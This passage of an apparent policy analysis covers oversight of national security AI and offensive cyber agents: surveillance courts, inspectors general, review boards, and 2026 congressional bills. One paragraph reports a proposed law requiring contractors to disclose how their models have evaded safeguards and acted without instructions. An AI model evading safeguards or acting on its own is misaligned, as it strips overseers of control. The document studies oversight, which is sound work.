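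| Delayed release | Past decisions, to everyone | Too late to change those decisions |
| Cleared outside reviewers | Secret files to the reviewers, conclusions to the public | More people who could leak |
| Judicial approval | The agency's request, to a judge | Delay, and usually only one side is heard |
| Inspectors general | Internal records, to an investigator | Usually after the event, with no power to give orders |
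| Company reporting duties | Incidents and flaws, to the government | A store of secrets worth stealing |
| Independent testing | A model's abilities, to the tester and sometimes the public | Needs early access and skilled staff |

Judges have clearly changed what agencies do. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews some American surveillance in secret, ruled in October 2011 that part of the NSA's collection of internet communications violated the Constitution. The NSA tightened its procedures, and the court approved them the next month. The public learned of the ruling only in 2013, when the government declassified it. Patel says such releases have helped outsiders assess whether surveillance is lawful. She thinks they suggest that agencies could reveal more about their use of AI than people commonly assume.

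Extending this method to American hacking of foreign systems would be a large change. Approving each operation would take time, although an emergency procedure like Britain's would reduce the delay. A court could instead review general rules. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the surveillance court periodically reviewed the ground rules for surveillance of foreigners abroad, without approving each of the nearly 300,000 people targeted in 2024. Patel suggests that these reviews could also cover the use of AI in that programme. A court could review the limits on hacking agents in the same way, and operations within those limits could then go ahead without waiting for the court.

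A judge who hears only from the government can be misled. Judges approved four FBI applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reported at least 17 significant errors or omissions in them. The FBI's director then ordered more than 40 changes. The inspector general found the faults because investigators could compare the applications with the FBI's own files. That supports Gaudion's proposal for an inspector general to audit the government's stockpile of flaws, whether or not a judge is involved.

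The evidence on outside reviewers with security clearances is encouraging but harder to interpret. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is an independent agency whose members can read classified files. In January 2014 it concluded that the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records lacked an adequate legal basis, and said it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the programme in 2015, but Edward Snowden's leak, a court ruling and public anger all contributed, and the board examined the programme only after the leak had made it public.

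Deeks suggests a similar board of experts for national security AI. Patel supports the idea but says the existing board would need a much broader mission and more resources. Its members would also need protection from dismissal. President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members in January 2025, leaving only one member. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board the same month.

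There is less evidence that published criteria and totals change decisions. Britain and the United States have published their criteria for keeping software flaws secret, but no public record links the disclosure of a particular flaw to that publication. Publishing the criteria did help critics such as Gaudion find the exemptions. The American yearly total would be much more useful if the government also published how many flaws it kept and how many were exempt. This would carry little risk if the figures combined all products.

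Pozen thinks reports to Congress work best when the law requires them in advance and specifies their contents in detail. But Congress can't predict everything it will need to know, and it depends on the executive branch to do what the law requires. The 2026 defence act told the Pentagon to create a security framework for the AI it buys and to send Congress a first status report by mid-June. The Washington Examiner's *Binders won't stop bullets*, an opinion article published after that deadline, argues that whether such a law has any effect depends on work done quietly inside the executive branch, months after Congress passes it.

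Reporting duties on companies are too new to have produced much evidence. The EU's duty to report exploited flaws took effect only in September 2026. Independent testing has already given the public useful facts, but not always in time to affect a decision. Britain's AI Security Institute published its test results for Mythos on 13 April, according to *Policy Pulse*, six days after Anthropic had announced the model's first users. The results let outsiders check Anthropic's claims about the model's danger, but only after the company had chosen its first partners.

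### When rivals have no such checks

Scrutiny in democracies doesn't bind China or Russia. Deeks recognises in her book that China faces fewer legal and values-based constraints on military AI. If an American agency had to wait for a judge and a Chinese one didn't, the Chinese agency might reach a target first or learn how to defend it. This is a serious objection to requiring advance approval for operations that must happen within hours.

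Delay is a poor objection to auditing past decisions or publishing a list of criteria, because neither would slow down a current operation. A lack of scrutiny also harms authoritarian governments. Pozen argues that officials in a closed group are more likely to reinforce each other's biases and miss facts that outsiders could have told them, and that argument isn't specific to the United States.

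Unchecked decisions can also weaken defence at home. The Bulwark opinion article *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where's Congress?* criticises the June 2026 decision that made Anthropic pull back Mythos. Those who lost access included NSA analysts who were using it to find flaws in classified American networks. If the rules had required agreement from both the Commerce and Defense Departments, the problem might have been exposed within a day.

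Such a rule wouldn't guarantee a better decision. The Defense Department was in a legal fight with Anthropic and might have agreed to the order. Reviewers can also be too cautious, because people may blame them for an operation that goes wrong but seldom for one they prevented. The June order is therefore better evidence for a quick second opinion than for a long public process.

### Proposals in Congress

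In *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*, Deeks (2023) proposed that Congress use the covert-action law as a model for regulating high-risk AI in national security. Her book develops this proposal into a statute that would restrict such systems, require reports to Congress, keep AI out of nuclear command and create a joint congressional committee on AI. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Deeks favours procedures because people usually find them easier to agree on than substantive limits. For example, two senators may disagree about whether an AI agent should ever attack a power grid but agree that a senior official must approve any such attack in writing.

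Patel notes that covert-action law assumes a distinct operation that someone can report, but a military AI system may run all day in the background. Congress would have to say which of the system's decisions or failures require a notice. Members would also need enough expertise to understand the notices. Patel wanted agencies to publish summaries of their inventories of high-impact AI systems, but the Biden memorandum that required the inventories is no longer in force.

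On 2 June 2026, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced a bill that resembles Deeks's proposal. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) covers AI that supports cyber operations likely to have effects outside the Pentagon's own systems. An official at least as senior as an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve each such application in writing before the military first used it in a real mission. The Pentagon would have to test it under realistic conditions, review its legality, keep logs and make sure that trained operators could shut it down. The defense secretary would normally have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before the first use of each category of application, but could do so up to 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances.

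The bill would close some of the gaps in the fuel depot example, because someone would have to name the people accountable for the agent and document its known ways of failing. But each notice is for a category of AI, so Congress might receive one notice about hacking agents and then no further notice under this rule when the Pentagon used them against a new country. The bill also applies only to the Defense Department, so it would cover the NSA but not the CIA. An agent that only copied files might not count as having an effect.

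In October, Gillibrand and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that these companies would have to tell the department who can access their model weights, how their models have evaded safeguards and what the models have done without instructions. They would have 72 hours to report incidents such as the theft of a model, and seven days to report serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour. Banks presents the bill as protection against spies and insider threats, while Gillibrand says that the Pentagon is moving towards deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". Their different reasons may help the bill attract support from both parties. However, the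 bill would only give the Pentagon more information about its suppliers, and would not open the Pentagon itself to more public scrutiny.

Other proposals would set up investigations of incidents. Markey's September bill would create a five-member board with the power to summon witnesses, according to Johnson. The president would appoint members to five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three could belong to one party. The board would examine hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, including near misses, without assigning legal fault. Companies might be franker with a board that can't fine them, but its findings would have no direct legal force. Because the board would look at harm to American systems, it might never examine an American agent that damaged a foreign hospital.

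In November, members of both parties proposed a bill to create a cyber and AI review board and set safeguards for the government's own AI agents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Senator Mark Warner has a separate bill to improve how the government tracks AI security and safety incidents (U.S. Senate, 2026, *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*).

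Support for new rules comes from both parties, but mostly from Democrats. Seven of the 26 founding members of the House's AI Safety and Innovation Caucus are Republicans, according to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026), which describes the White House as steadfastly opposed to regulating AI. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in early December House Democrats signalled that they would investigate AI companies and seek new regulations, while Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing laws. The Republican complaint has some force for hacks by companies' models, which existing computer crime and consumer laws may cover. But enforcing existing rules wouldn't help with an AI agent that the Pentagon uses, because the directive on autonomous weapons exempts cyber capabilities.

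Members of both parties agree more easily on helping defenders. In May a group of House members asked the National Cyber Director to work with industry on a plan for handling large numbers of AI-discovered flaws, and to give more trusted defenders controlled access to the models (letter from the Office of Rep. Latta). In November Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the White House to start a national defensive effort, warning that attackers can use AI to exploit weaknesses faster than many organisations can respond (Greig and Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*). If an agency knows about a flaw that the product's maker doesn't, faster repairs would reduce the harm only once somebody else finds the flaw or the agency discloses it.
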